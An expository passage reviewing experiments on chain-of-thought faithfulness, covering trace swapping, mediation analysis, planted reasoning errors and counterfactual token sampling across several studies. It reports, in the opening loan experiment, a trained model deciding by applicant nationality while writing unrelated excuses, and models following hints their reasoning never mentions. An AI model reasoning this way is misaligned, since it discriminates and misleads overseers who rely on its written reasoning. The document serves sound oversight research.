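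Another commenter on the loan experiment accepted that the trace influenced the recommendation but doubted that this meant much. The commenter suggested that the model might choose a recommendation based on the applicant's nationality, write excuses for it, and then read the recommendation back from the excuses, because a whole trace is hard to ignore in favour of one word in the prompt. The trace would then only store a decision the model had already made. Such reasoning would be post-hoc but have a small direct effect, whereas post-hoc reasoning usually goes with a large one. The commenter expected the model to depend less on the trace after longer or noisier training, since nationality predicts the reward more reliably than the excuses do, and suggested letting the model continue reasoning after the swap to see if it would recover.

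Arditi agreed that the model seemed to use its traces as reliable caches, but replied that the aim was to study what models naturally learn in this setting, and that the model could have learned to ignore its trace but had not. Arditi also ran the suggested test, omitting the marker that closes the reasoning section so that the model could add to the frozen trace. The share of unchanged recommendations fell from 85% to 75%. In one case, the old trace pointed toward rejection, but the model added a sentence about the applicant's relatively high income and accepted the application.

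In a more extreme version, Arditi deleted the second half of each trace, which left about 150 tokens, and let the model write the rest. About 37% of recommendations stayed the same. If the model had rewritten the whole trace for the new nationality, only about 1% should have stayed the same, given how closely it follows the rule. The first half of the trace was therefore enough to keep about a third of the recommendations the same. Copying a verdict from the last sentence can't explain this, because that sentence had been deleted. More likely, the early sentences already lean one way, as in the two descriptions of the $1,090 shortfall, and the model often continues in the same direction.

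However, the model mostly does not need the trace. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* (2025), a later LessWrong post, reports that when Arditi made the trained model give its recommendation immediately, it followed the nationality rule 73.6% of the time with the original prompt and 81.3% with a prompt that did not ask for reasoning. Guessing would score 50%. The post calls the model's reasoning vestigial and says the unfamiliar format caused the drop from 99.5%. "Vestigial" is a reasonable word, but the model still uses the trace. When the trace and the nationality pointed in opposite directions, the recommendation followed the trace 85% of the time.

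### Cutting the trace before its conclusion

To prevent the model from copying its answer from the trace, it is better to cut the trace at several points than to cut it once before the conclusion. The point where the trace reaches a conclusion is hard to identify, because a phrase such as "likely to repay" gives the answer away without using the word "approve". At each cut, the experimenter keeps the text before it, closes the reasoning section, and reads the answer under both versions of the question. The difference between the two answers is the direct effect, which the experimenter plots against the amount of trace kept.

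Suppose two models each write the same four-sentence trace for an American applicant. The experimenter changes the applicant to a Canadian and measures the rise in the probability of "approve". With one sentence kept, say that Model 1 approves with probability 0.20 for the American and 0.65 for the Canadian, a direct effect of 0.45. The full results, all invented, are:

| Sentences kept | Last sentence kept | Direct effect, Model 1 | Direct effect, Model 2 |
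|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (none) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | Expenses exceed income by $1,090. | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 2 | The applicant is close to retirement. | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| 3 | The application mentions no savings. | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 4 | The loan should be rejected. | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Freezing the whole trace makes the two models look identical, but cutting it earlier shows how they differ. As the written reasons accumulate, Model 1's answer depends more on them and less on nationality. Model 2's answer depends on nationality until the verdict appears in the trace, and then the model copies the verdict, so its first three sentences have almost no effect on its answer.

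The left end of such a curve calls for some caution, because cutting the trace early makes the model answer sooner than it normally would. With no trace, the loan model's accuracy differed by almost eight points between two prompts, so part of any effect at that end may come from the prompt's wording.

It also matters whether the model has to answer at the cut or can continue reasoning, as in Arditi's follow-up. If it continues, it writes the new text with the changed question in its context, and any influence of that text counts towards the direct effect. An immediate answer shows how much the kept sentences influence the answer relative to the question at that point in the trace, while continuing shows how far they commit the model to an outcome, so a curve that mixes the two would be hard to interpret.

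### Hints that the trace never mentions

Zaman and Srivastava changed the question by adding a hint instead of altering a fact. They used the professor and metadata hints, and also a hint in which black squares mark the right option in some worked examples and the suggested option in the question itself. The suggested option was a random one other than what the model had picked without a hint. They analysed only traces that did not mention the hint.

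The three smaller models (Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-4B) answered 2,376 questions from ARC-Easy and 500 from OpenbookQA, both multiple-choice science tests, and 229 yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-3-32B answered the OpenbookQA and StrategyQA questions.

The hints differed greatly in strength. On ARC-Easy, the metadata hint changed Gemma's answer to the suggested option on 2,282 questions, the professor hint on 1,427 and the black squares on only 69. A second model, used as a judge, classified 1,181 of the 1,427 professor-hint traces as not acknowledging the hint's influence. That count is probably too high, because in a check on 100 responses the judge identified only 31% of the acknowledgements that human readers found.

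The professor hint's direct and indirect effects on the smaller models were often similar in size, and the larger effect varied by model. For Gemma, the direct effect was significantly larger on ARC-Easy and OpenbookQA. For Llama-3-8B, the indirect effect was larger on OpenbookQA and StrategyQA. The hint also had a significant indirect effect on Llama-3.3-70B on both of its datasets, and on Qwen-3-32B on StrategyQA. Qwen's OpenbookQA traces all contained words related to the hint, so the analysis could not include them.

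The kind of hint made a more consistent difference. The direct effect was generally larger with the metadata hint, while the indirect effect was generally larger with the black squares. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that this is because metadata reveals the answer outright, so the model can adopt it and write a justification afterwards. They think the squares are subtler and influence the answer through the reasoning.

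These results are harder to interpret because the sample traces in the paper end by stating an answer, which the model could simply copy. One question was what kind of electrical path a computer needs. Without a hint, the model wrote that the path must be complete and chose "closed". With a metadata hint, it wrote that the path must be unobstructed and concluded that it must be "open". If this second trace is placed after the unhinted question, it can raise the probability of "open" through the bad argument about obstruction or just through its last line. The indirect effect includes both, so it shows that the hint influenced the answer through text that didn't mention the hint, but not that it did so through the argument. Cutting the traces off before the last line would help separate the two effects.

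Copying has the opposite implication for the direct effect. In that test, the trace comes from the unhinted question and ends by naming an option other than the hinted one, so the hint can change the answer only if the model departs from the trace's conclusion. A sizeable direct effect is therefore good evidence that the hint can influence the answer without acting through the trace.

Zaman and Srivastava also measured the combined probability of all the options that the hint did not suggest. The indirect effect was larger than the direct one more often on this score than on the probability of the suggested option. Some probability must therefore have gone to tokens other than the option labels, because otherwise the two scores would have summed to 1. This can easily happen when a model is about to write "(A)" and the experimenter scores only "A". A forced trace could change the format of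 the answer as well as its content, so the total probability on the labels is worth checking in each run.

### When the trace contradicts the question

In the loan experiment, the researchers excluded traces that mentioned nationality. Otherwise, some frozen traces would have described a Canadian applicant as American, and the recommendation would have depended partly on which description the model followed.

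For many questions, such a contradiction is unavoidable. If the right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm has its first leg changed to 9 cm, the correct perimeter becomes 9 + 12 + 15 = 36, but the frozen trace still contains √(25 + 144) = 13 and 5 + 12 + 13 = 30. A model that follows the trace would answer 30, and one that follows the question would answer 36. A model could also take the legs from the question and the third side from the trace, and answer 9 + 12 + 13 = 34. Recording only whether the answer changed would lump 34 and 36 together, even though only 34 depends on the trace.

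The more serious problem is that a contradiction between the question and the trace may change how the model gets its answer. Suppose a model normally copies its answer from the trace, but recalculates from the question whenever the two disagree. When each question is paired with its own trace, the probability of answering 36 is 0 for the old question and 1 for the new one. When the traces are swapped, the model recalculates, so it answers 30 to the old question and 36 to the new one. The direct effect on the answer 36 is therefore 1 and the indirect effect is 0, the same as for a model that never uses its trace, even though this model takes its answer from the trace in every normal run.

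The opposite mistake is also possible. A model might normally take its answer from the question but follow the trace when the two conflict, because it treats the trace as a record of checks it has already made. The direct effect would then be small even though the trace made no difference in normal runs. In both cases the experiment correctly estimates the direct effect as defined. But every mixed run, unlike a normal run, contains a conflict between the question and the trace, so the result may describe how the model resolves conflicts rather than how it usually answers.

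Kang and colleagues conclude from their addition experiments that intervening on a trace can change the mechanism researchers want to measure. When they altered a step and let GPT-OSS-20B continue writing, it explicitly identified and corrected the error in 73% of the 60 continuations they labelled by hand. If the trace is frozen and followed by an immediate answer, the model cannot write a correction, so the experimenter cannot see whether it detected the error.

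Changing a fact that the trace doesn't mention avoids an explicit contradiction, but the model may still be unlikely to write that trace for the new question. The loan model learned to write favourable traces for Canadians and unfavourable ones for Americans, so it would almost never write an unfavourable trace for a Canadian. This was part of the commenter's objection to the 85% figure. With an open model, an experimenter can check for this problem by comparing the probability the model assigns to the old trace after each version of the question. If the probability falls sharply, the model would rarely write that trace for the new question, so its answer is weaker evidence about normal runs.

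## Replacing the reasoning with a counterfactual version

The indirect effect comes from the reverse experiment, which keeps the question and changes the trace. It takes five steps:

1. Ask the original question and save the trace.
2. Change the question so that its answer changes, and save the trace the model writes for the new version.
3. Put the new trace after the original question, close the reasoning section and read the answer.
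4. Do the same with the original trace.
5. Subtract the result of step 4 from the result of step 3.

In the triangle example, the experimenter would take the model's reasoning for legs of 9 cm and 12 cm, which ends in 36, and place it after the question about legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. If the model then answers 36, it is following the inserted reasoning even though it conflicts with the question.

### Where the new trace comes from

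The new trace can come from the tested model or, if that model is too weak to write a usable one, from a stronger model. The source can change the measured effect a lot, in either direction. In tests by Paul and colleagues on StrategyQA, replacing the trace lowered ChatGPT's accuracy by 15.3 points with its own traces but only 2.6 with GPT-4's. LLaMA-2 70B's accuracy fell by 12.1 points with its own traces and 24.1 with GPT-4's. On GSM8K, the source made little difference to ChatGPT, whose accuracy fell by 56.3 points with its own traces and 57.8 with GPT-4's.

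The experimenter can also add a hint to the prompt, save the trace the model produces, and place it after the same question without the hint. The facts in the question stay the same, so the trace doesn't contradict them. But this only measures how much of the hint's influence passes through the trace, which may differ from how much the model relies on its trace in general.

### The Vulcan and Neptune study

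Paul and colleagues believe theirs was the first study to apply mediation analysis to chains of thought. They used 500 questions from StrategyQA, 300 from GSM8K and 175 from Causal Understanding, a set about cause and effect. For StrategyQA and Causal Understanding, GPT-4 rewrote each question so that its answer changed, for example by replacing Vulcan with Neptune. Because models can be sensitive to the wording of instructions, the researchers wrote several prompts and picked one at random each time. They then removed invalid or poor questions by hand. For GSM8K, software replaced the numbers in each problem.

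The natural effects, in points of accuracy lost, were:

| Task | Model | Accuracy | Indirect effect | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | ChatGPT | 69.2 | 15.3 | 9.1 |
| StrategyQA | GPT-4 | 93.5 | 40.0 | 22.2 |
| GSM8K | ChatGPT | 70.1 | 56.3 | 1.0 |
| GSM8K | GPT-4 | 81.1 | 21.0 | 30.0 |
| Causal Understanding | ChatGPT | 58.8 | 21.1 | 27.4 |
| Causal Understanding | GPT-4 | 72.5 | 29.1 | 48.0 |

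Given the wrong trace on GSM8K, ChatGPT lost about four fifths of its original accuracy and GPT-4 lost about a quarter. With 300 problems, each accuracy figure has a standard error of around 3 points, so chance doesn't explain the gap. The direct effects are consistent with this difference, provided that the original answer counts as correct in every run. ChatGPT almost always kept that answer when the question changed but the trace didn't, while GPT-4 often gave a different one.

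When Paul and colleagues looked at GPT-4's outputs, they found that it identified the replacement steps as wrong and went on to write correct ones. The mismatch was easy to detect because the trace contained different numbers from the problem above it. GPT-4's final answer may then have depended entirely on the steps it had just added, in which case it did use a chain of thought, though not the one the experimenters supplied. The score of 21.0 therefore partly measures how well GPT-4 detected that a trace didn't belong to the question, and it doesn't establish that GPT-4 made less use of its reasoning.

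Two of the published examples raise a similar problem. One question was whether members of the Green Party of England and Wales can vote in the USA. The replacement trace claimed that the party was registered in the USA and that people living in England could vote in US elections. GPT-4 still answered no, which the study counts as a failure to follow the reasoning, although the trace's premises were false. The other question was whether an albatross could fly from Bucharest to New York without a rest. The replacement trace stated that it couldn't if the distance were more than 15,000 km. The real distance is 7,670 km, so LLaMA-3-70B was arguably right to keep answering yes, but the study also counts this as a failure.

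Paul and colleagues also found smaller indirect effects on longer problems. For LLaMA-3-70B, the effect fell from 66.9 points on GSM8K problems with two reasoning steps to 37.5 on those with six. They interpret this as a sign of less faithful reasoning, but longer problems are usually harder. If the model solved fewer of them to begin with, its accuracy could not drop as far.

Their suggestion that training on human feedback discourages models from using their traces is even weaker. With GPT-4's traces on GSM8K, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat fits the suggestion, with an indirect effect of 1.4 and a direct effect of 36.7. But ChatGPT and Stable Vicuna-13B were also trained on human feedback, and their indirect effects (57.8 and 45.1) were much larger than their direct effects (16.6 and 2.4).

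These models are all several generations old, and none wrote a separate thinking section before answering, so their results are weak evidence about current models. Newer studies test reasoning models, sample many continuations from each trace, and use tasks where an edited trace implies exactly one answer.

### Why the new trace must favour a different answer

Suppose the original question is 36 + 59 and the changed one is 37 + 58. Both sums are 95, so swapping the traces leaves the answer at 95 whether or not the model uses its trace. Such pairs pull the average indirect effect towards zero. If they make up a fifth of the data and the effect is 0.5 on the rest, the study will report 0.4.

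The new trace should support a different answer from the one the model gave by itself. It isn't enough for the correct answers to differ, because the model may have got the original question wrong. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) had OpenAI's o3 write a subtly flawed argument for a wrong answer to each of 7,186 problems. They put the argument at the start of the tested model's thinking section and let the model continue. They tested 12 open reasoning models and counted only the cases where the argument favoured a different answer from the model's own. On maths problems, 87% of cases qualified. When the task was to judge whether a scientific paper was acceptable, only 47% did, because the models had often reached the flawed verdict without help.

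The models passed the test in 50.3% of the qualifying cases. Averages ranged from 24% on code to 70% on legal decisions, with maths at 28%. A model passed if the inserted argument changed its later reasoning or its answer, and if its reasoning and answer were consistent or it explained any change of position. The pass rate therefore does not measure an indirect effect. Most failures came from inconsistency rather than from a lack of influence.

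By this definition, a model also fails if it openly identifies the planted flaw and returns to its original answer, because neither its reasoning nor its answer has changed. Han and colleagues attribute the low scores on maths and code partly to silent corrections, since a model has to fix an error in those subjects before the solution can work. As with GPT-4, some of the failures may occur because the model is good at catching mistakes.

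### Moving a hinted trace one sentence at a time

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, moved reasoning traces from prompts with a hint to prompts without one. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B, an open reasoning model, MMLU questions with and without a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong option. The model answered each question 100 times in each condition. The researchers kept 40 questions on which the hint made the hinted answer at least 10 percentage points more common. For each question, they hand-picked one trace that led to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

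They then cut each trace after its first sentence, put that sentence under the question without the hint, and let the model continue 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end of the trace.

The more of the trace they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for most of it. In Zaman and Srivastava's experiment, the model could copy the answer from the last line of the trace. That is less of a concern here, because the hinted answer became more common long before the last line. Across all the traces, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained the hint, which suggests that the hint made the model less likely to stop and reconsider. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", and a later section discusses what it implies for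 faithfulness.

However, some of the increase would have appeared without any hint, because the researchers chose traces that ended in the hinted answer. Suppose a model with no hint picks option B in 20 runs out of 100. If we cut the traces from those 20 runs at every sentence, the share of continuations that end in B has to rise from about 20% at the start to nearly 100% at the end. The researchers could control for this by comparing the curve for hinted traces with the curve for unhinted traces that reached the same wrong answers. To estimate the hint's average indirect effect, they would need a random sample of hinted traces, including those that ended in other answers.

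A rise in the curve of less than about 14 percentage points after a single sentence could also be noise. With 100 continuations, a share near 50% has a standard error of 5 points, and the difference between two neighbouring shares has a standard error of about 7.

### Reasoning that implies exactly one answer

In ordinary prose, it is often unclear which answer an altered trace supports, as the albatross example shows. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using tasks where a fixed rule turns the intermediate reasoning into the answer. In one task, the model grades a chemistry answer by marking each item on a checklist true or false, and the grade is the number of items marked true. In one example, Qwen-3 8B marked seven items true and gave a grade of 7. When the researchers changed one of those items to false and asked for the grade again, the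 model gave 6.

The study tested 12 open models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters, all at temperature zero. It introduced an error into the structure if the model had produced a correct one, and corrected it otherwise. The table shows how often the answer matched the structure, averaged over the 12 models.

| Task | Structure | Before the edit | After the edit | Both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
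| Grading chemistry answers | Checklist | 63% | 58% | 46% |
| Checking factual claims | Answers to sub-questions | 70% | 55% | 46% |
| Checking statements against a table | Database-style query | 29% | 48% | 22% |
| Predicting a program's output | Record of each variable's value | 46% | 30% | 23% |

Somov and colleagues focus on the gap between the "before" and "both" columns. They conclude that these structures influence a model's answer as context, but that the model doesn't reliably base its answer on them.

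That gap exaggerates the problem, because the "both" column counts only cases where the model succeeds twice. A model that always works from the checklist but miscounts 30% of the time at random would score 70% before the edit, 70% after it and 49% on both, a gap of 21 points, without ever ignoring an edit. It is fairer to compare "before" with "after". The match rate then fell by about 15 points for factual claims and 16 for programs but only slightly for chemistry, and it rose by 19 for tables.

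The programs give the clearest evidence that models bypass the structure. Take a function that adds one to its input and doubles the result. For an input of 3, the intermediate value is 4 and the output is 8. If an experimenter changes the 4 to 6, the output should be 12 according to the edited record, although running the code still gives 8. Answers from Qwen3-235B, the largest model, matched its record 74% of the time before the edits and only 17% afterwards. The model can probably run short programs without the record, so it doesn't need to rely on a wrong one.

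The researchers then had the models pass the structure to a tool that applied the rule for them. The gap fell below 3 points in most cases, and the researchers concluded that much of it came from the difficulty of applying the rule. But the tool also prevents the model from answering from the question, since the model only has to copy the structure into the tool call. The result shows that a model can pass on an edited structure, but not that it would base its own answer on one.

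Telling models to trust the structure didn't reliably help either. When the prompt warned Qwen-3 8B that the structure might have been altered and told it to treat the structure as the ultimate truth, its score in the "both" column rose from 52% to 63% on chemistry but fell from 31% to 21% on factual claims. Training the model to prefer answers that followed the edits raised the chemistry score to 73%, but the score on factual claims was 29%.

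Models generally followed edits that introduced errors more often than edits that corrected them. Somov and colleagues conclude that disrupting an answer is easier than repairing one. But the questions also differ between the two kinds of edit, because corrections apply only where the model got the structure wrong, and those questions are probably harder.

### How one particular trace would have gone

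These experiments all estimate averages or rates over many cases, but someone investigating a single bad decision may want to know how its trace would have gone without the hint. If they run the model again without the hint, the new trace will differ both because the hint is gone and because the software has made new random choices. To isolate the hint's effect, they have to keep the random choices the same.

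*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) and *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) independently proposed a way to do this with Gumbel-max sampling. For each possible next token, the software adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of the token's probability. It then picks the token with the highest total. This method picks each token with exactly the probability the model gave it. The experimenter can then change the prompt, which changes the probabilities, and reuse the same random numbers.

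Suppose there are only two tokens, A and B, with random numbers 0.20 and 0.50:

| Probabilities of A and B | Total for A | Total for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 (original prompt) | −0.51 + 0.20 = −0.31 | −0.92 + 0.50 = −0.42 | A |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | −0.36 + 0.20 = −0.16 | −1.20 + 0.50 = −0.70 | A |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | −0.69 + 0.20 = −0.49 | −0.69 + 0.50 = −0.19 | B |

If the model originally chose A and the new prompt makes A more likely, reusing the random numbers always produces A again. Chatzi and colleagues call this property counterfactual stability. If the new prompt lowers the probability of A from 0.6 to 0.5, the model still chooses A in 0.5/0.6, or 83%, of the runs that originally chose it. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that reusing the random numbers always makes the originally observed token more likely than a fresh draw would.

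Average effects don't need any of this. If the new prompt raises the probability of A from 0.6 to 0.7, the possible pairs of choices are:

| Original choice, new choice | Fresh random numbers | Same random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| A, B | 0.18 | 0 |
| B, A | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| B, B | 0.12 | 0.30 |

Whether the paired runs use fresh random numbers or the same ones, A appears in 60% of the original runs and 70% of the new ones, so the average effect is 0.1. The indirect effect depends only on such averages, so ordinary sampling is enough to estimate it. But the choice changes in 46% of pairs with fresh random numbers and in only 10% with the same ones. A claim that the hint changed a particular trace therefore depends on which pairing the experimenter uses.

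The counterfactual also depends on how the software samples tokens. Suppose a new prompt changes the probabilities of three tokens from 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the model originally produced the middle one. With Gumbel-max sampling, it would certainly produce that token again. Another common method lays the tokens end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and picks the one where a random point lands. The middle token's range moves from 0.3–0.6 to 0.4–0.8, so a point at 0.35 now picks the first token instead. This switch happens in a third of the runs that originally produced the middle token. Both methods give the same probabilities for every prompt, so, as Ravfogel and colleagues explain, no amount of ordinary sampling can show which counterfactual is right.

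To reuse the random numbers, Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator at every position. Restarting with the same seed isn't enough if the experimenter has forced the first part of the trace, because the software then draws fewer tokens and its random numbers no longer line up with the right positions. Ravfogel and colleagues handle text whose random numbers nobody saved. They draw a total for the token that appears in the text, draw lower totals for all the others, and subtract the model's scores from these totals to recover random numbers that could have produced the text. Many sets of random numbers fit the same text, so this gives a range of possible counterfactual texts.

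In one experiment, Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B invent people for a census, then changed each person's sex and reused the random numbers. They measured the direct effect on income by holding fixed the attributes listed before income, such as occupation, and the total effect by letting the attributes listed after sex change too. After the change, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell and most women's stayed the same or rose, although the original men and women had the same median income.

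Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, shows how fresh random numbers can mislead someone who is studying a single run. In Mahale's example, an AI agent takes four steps, each producing 0 or 1:

- Steps 1 and 3 are coin flips that affect nothing.
- Step 2 is a coin flip that affects step 4 and the outcome.
- Step 4 copies step 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise reverses it.
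- The outcome is the average of steps 2 and 4.

In one run, steps 2 and 4 both produced 1, so the outcome was 1. Redoing step 1 and everything after it with fresh random numbers gives an average outcome of 0.5. Step 1 therefore appears to have an effect of −0.5, the same as step 2, even though step 1 affects nothing. If the later steps reuse their original random numbers, the effect of step 1 is zero and that of step 2 is still −0.5. The false effect comes from comparing an average with a single run. Comparing the average outcome when step 1 is kept with the average when it is redone would also remove the false effect.

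Reusing random numbers can also hide a real effect. In the 10% of runs where step 4 reverses step 2, the two steps always produce one 1 and one 0, so the outcome is 0.5 whatever step 2 produces. Redoing step 2 in these runs appears to have no effect, even though step 2 has a direct effect of size 0.25.

### When shared random numbers save samples

Even for averages, sharing random numbers between two conditions can reduce noise. Statisticians call this the method of common random numbers. It works because

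Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y),

where X and Y are the scores in the two conditions. With independent random numbers, the covariance is zero. With shared ones, it is positive if the same draws tend to raise both scores.

In the example where the probability of A rises from 0.6 to 0.7, suppose each run scores 1 for A and 0 for B. The variance of the difference is 0.24 + 0.21 = 0.45 with independent random numbers and 0.09 with shared ones, so sharing them requires only a fifth as many samples. But suppose instead that A is the correct answer to the old question and B to the new one, and each run scores 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The same draws now tend to raise one score and lower the other, so sharing them increases the variance from 0.45 to 0.81. Scoring the same answer in both conditions is therefore safer than scoring accuracy.

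Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, measured how many fewer samples are needed to compare models on the same questions when the models share random numbers. For Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, sharing random numbers reduced the number of samples needed by 40% on computer science questions. The reduction reached 75% for very similar models and disappeared for very different ones.

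Long traces are likely to benefit less from shared randomness, because one different token changes the context for everything after it. Mahale considers two sets of token probabilities that differ by 0.18, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences. The best possible way to share randomness picks the same token 82% of the time. At that rate, ten tokens in a row would match only about 14% of the time. The method that lays tokens out on a line picked the same token as little as 0.4% of the time for a large vocabulary.

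To measure the direct effect, the experimenter already puts the same trace under both questions, which removes much of the noise without special sampling. The indirect effect compares two different traces, so generating both with the same random numbers helps most when the change to the prompt is small, such as a short hint. *Cord* (2026) notes that at temperature zero there are no random draws to share.

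But temperature zero doesn't guarantee identical reruns. Mahale cites a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different texts, because the server's calculations varied slightly with how many requests it was processing together. An experimenter who wants to replay a particular trace needs software that prevents this variation, as well as the saved random numbers.

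## Editing, deleting and corrupting single steps

Replacing a whole trace can show that an answer depends on the trace, but not which part it depends on. Researchers change single steps to find that out. In the triangle example, they could change 13 to 14, delete the line containing 13, or replace that line with an unrelated sentence. They can then ask for the answer immediately or let the model continue reasoning, and the two methods can give different results about which steps matter.

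### Four early tests

Many later studies build on four tests that Lanham and colleagues ran in 2023. They designed each one to rule out a particular way for a trace to be unfaithful, not to prove that a trace is faithful. Applied to the calculation 5! = 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 = 120, the tests are:

| Test | What the model gets | What the test isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | The trace up to "1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5" | Whether the missing sentences affect the answer |
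| Added mistake | A line giving the product as 100, after which the model writes the rest | Whether an error in one step reaches the answer |
| Paraphrase | The start of the trace in other words, after which the model writes the rest | Whether the exact wording carries information that a reader would miss |
| Filler text | Rows of dots | Whether extra computation helps without any content |

Early answering produced the dependence scores quoted in the first section. Adding mistakes produced higher scores on all eight tasks, from 0.07 on easy science questions (against 0.02 for early answering) to 0.52 on algebra problems (against 0.44). In one algebra problem, 30% of a population own a TV, and 24% of those own at least four, so the answer is 7.2%. When the planted mistake changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not an option, and picked 4.67%, the closest option below it.

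Some of the increase over early answering may come from resampling rather than from the mistakes. The model generated the rest of each trace again after the mistake, and a new sample sometimes ends in a different answer even after a correct step. A fair comparison would also resample the rest of the trace after the original sentence, and subtract how often the answer changes in that case.

Paraphrasing the trace made little difference to accuracy, so its benefit did not seem to come from information hidden in its phrasing. The dots brought no gain and slightly lowered accuracy on some tasks.

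Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models often depended less on their traces than smaller ones did, and that models depended less on their traces for easier addition problems. Perhaps a model follows its written steps mainly when it can't do the task without them.

### Planting an error and letting the model continue

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this idea on a larger scale. Their procedure has five steps:

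1. Find a question that the model answers correctly with at least three steps of reasoning.
2. Alter one step, a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the trace.
3. Delete everything after the altered step.
4. Have the model continue from there to a new answer.
5. Compare the new answer with the old one and classify what happened.

In their example, someone with 5 apples buys 3 more, so the original step gives 5 + 3 = 8. The altered step has her buy 7 and gives 5 + 7 = 12. The model can then do one of three things:

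- Silent bypass: it concludes that she has 8 apples, without mentioning the altered step.
- Self-correction: it points out that the problem says 3, not 7, and returns to 8.
- Error propagation: it accepts the altered step and answers 12.

Experimenters keep the question the same and change a step in the trace, as in a test of the indirect effect, but they choose the new step instead of taking it from the model. The measured effect also includes any change the altered step causes in later reasoning.

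Error propagation is good evidence that the answer depends on the altered step, provided that a harmless edit would have left the answer to the same question unchanged. A bypass shows only that the answer didn't depend on that step. The answer may still depend on steps the model added afterwards, as with GPT-4 in the Vulcan and Neptune study.

Jia and Mu's main results come from 21,238 continuations by Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small open chat model from Google. They used the benchmarks GSM8K, MMLU, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. They then repeated the test on two other small models. The table shows how often errors propagated, with each model's ordinary accuracy in brackets.

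| Benchmark | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.9% (86.5%) | 12.4% (55.3%) | 5.1% (38.5%) |
| MMLU | 22.3% (74.8%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 2.7% (52.4%) |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 40.9% (57.9%) | 65.5% (40.1%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

For Gemma and Llama, errors propagated more often on benchmarks where the model was less accurate. The DeepSeek model, which learned to reason from the traces of a larger reasoning model, was the least accurate of the three on GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard, but errors rarely propagated.

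Jia and Mu attribute this to reasoning training, which they think taught the model to check its work. But they altered only the visible steps that follow the model's thinking section. If the thinking section stayed in the context, it may have contained a complete, correct solution for the model to copy. An intact thinking section doesn't guarantee recovery, since the full DeepSeek-R1 followed bad steps after one in the addition experiment by Fu and colleagues. Still, the low rates are weak evidence of how the model treats errors in its thinking.

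### Difficulty or the kind of error?

The benchmarks differ both in difficulty and in the kind of error Jia and Mu introduced. On GSM8K, they changed numbers or operations. On the other two, they made verbal changes, such as confidently asserting a wrong answer, ruling out the right one or reversing a conclusion. The higher rates could therefore come from more persuasive errors.

Comparing MMLU with BIG-Bench Hard avoids this problem, because both got the same five kinds of verbal error. Each kind propagated more often on BIG-Bench Hard, by 13 to 24 percentage points. To separate the two explanations further, Jia and Mu also planted verbal errors in GSM8K and numerical ones in multistep arithmetic, a task from BIG-Bench Hard. Gemma's propagation rates were:

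| | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal error | 6.5% | 18.6% |
| Numerical error | 3.9% | 64.5% |

Moving to the harder task raises the rate by 12.1 points for verbal errors and 60.6 points for numerical ones. The interaction is the difference between these increases, 48.5 points, and is larger than any other effect in the table except the 60.6-point increase. Wrong numbers had the largest effect when the task was both hard and arithmetical. On two other BIG-Bench Hard tasks, evaluating true-or-false expressions and counting objects, numerical errors propagated slightly less often than verbal ones.

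Jia and Mu nevertheless conclude that difficulty matters far more than the kind of error. In a regression on all their data, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and the kind of error for 0.8%. These figures understate the effect of the kind of error, because the regression could not separate it from difficulty in multistep arithmetic, where the two interact most. The regression treated multistep arithmetic as its own level of difficulty, and the data at that level contained only numerical errors.

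The size of a numerical error mattered much less. Adding one to a number in multistep arithmetic gave a propagation rate of 68.1%, and more than doubling the number gave 64.5%.

Difficulty also depends on the model. *Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) compared 13 models on the same task. Each model received the start of a GSM8K solution, with one wrong equation in it, and had to finish the solution. Ministral 3B's accuracy fell from 80% with a correct start to 22% with the wrong equation, and Gemma 3 4B's fell from 95% to 39%. GPT-4o-mini's fell from 98% to 73%, GPT-5.2's fell from 99% to 92%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's did not fall. The study marks only the two largest falls as statistically significant, so the smaller differences between models are uncertain.

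In one problem, the planted equation was 42 + 14 = 54. GPT-4o-mini halved 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. In another, the partial solution contained the equation 40 − 7 = 89. Gemini 3 Flash labeled this a typo, recalculated, and got the right answer. The partial solutions came from the dataset, not from the models, so the experiment measures how planted errors affect the models' answers under controlled conditions.

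In *Decorative Chain-of-Thought*, Saffarini planted errors in the traces of 11 frontier models and found that the trace did not drive the answer in roughly a fifth of trials. A trial counted towards that fifth only if the answer stayed the same and the model could repeat the corrupted reasoning when asked. The second condition makes it less likely that the model failed to process the error, but it also means the figure isn't comparable with a plain count of unchanged answers.

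### How the scoring changes the result
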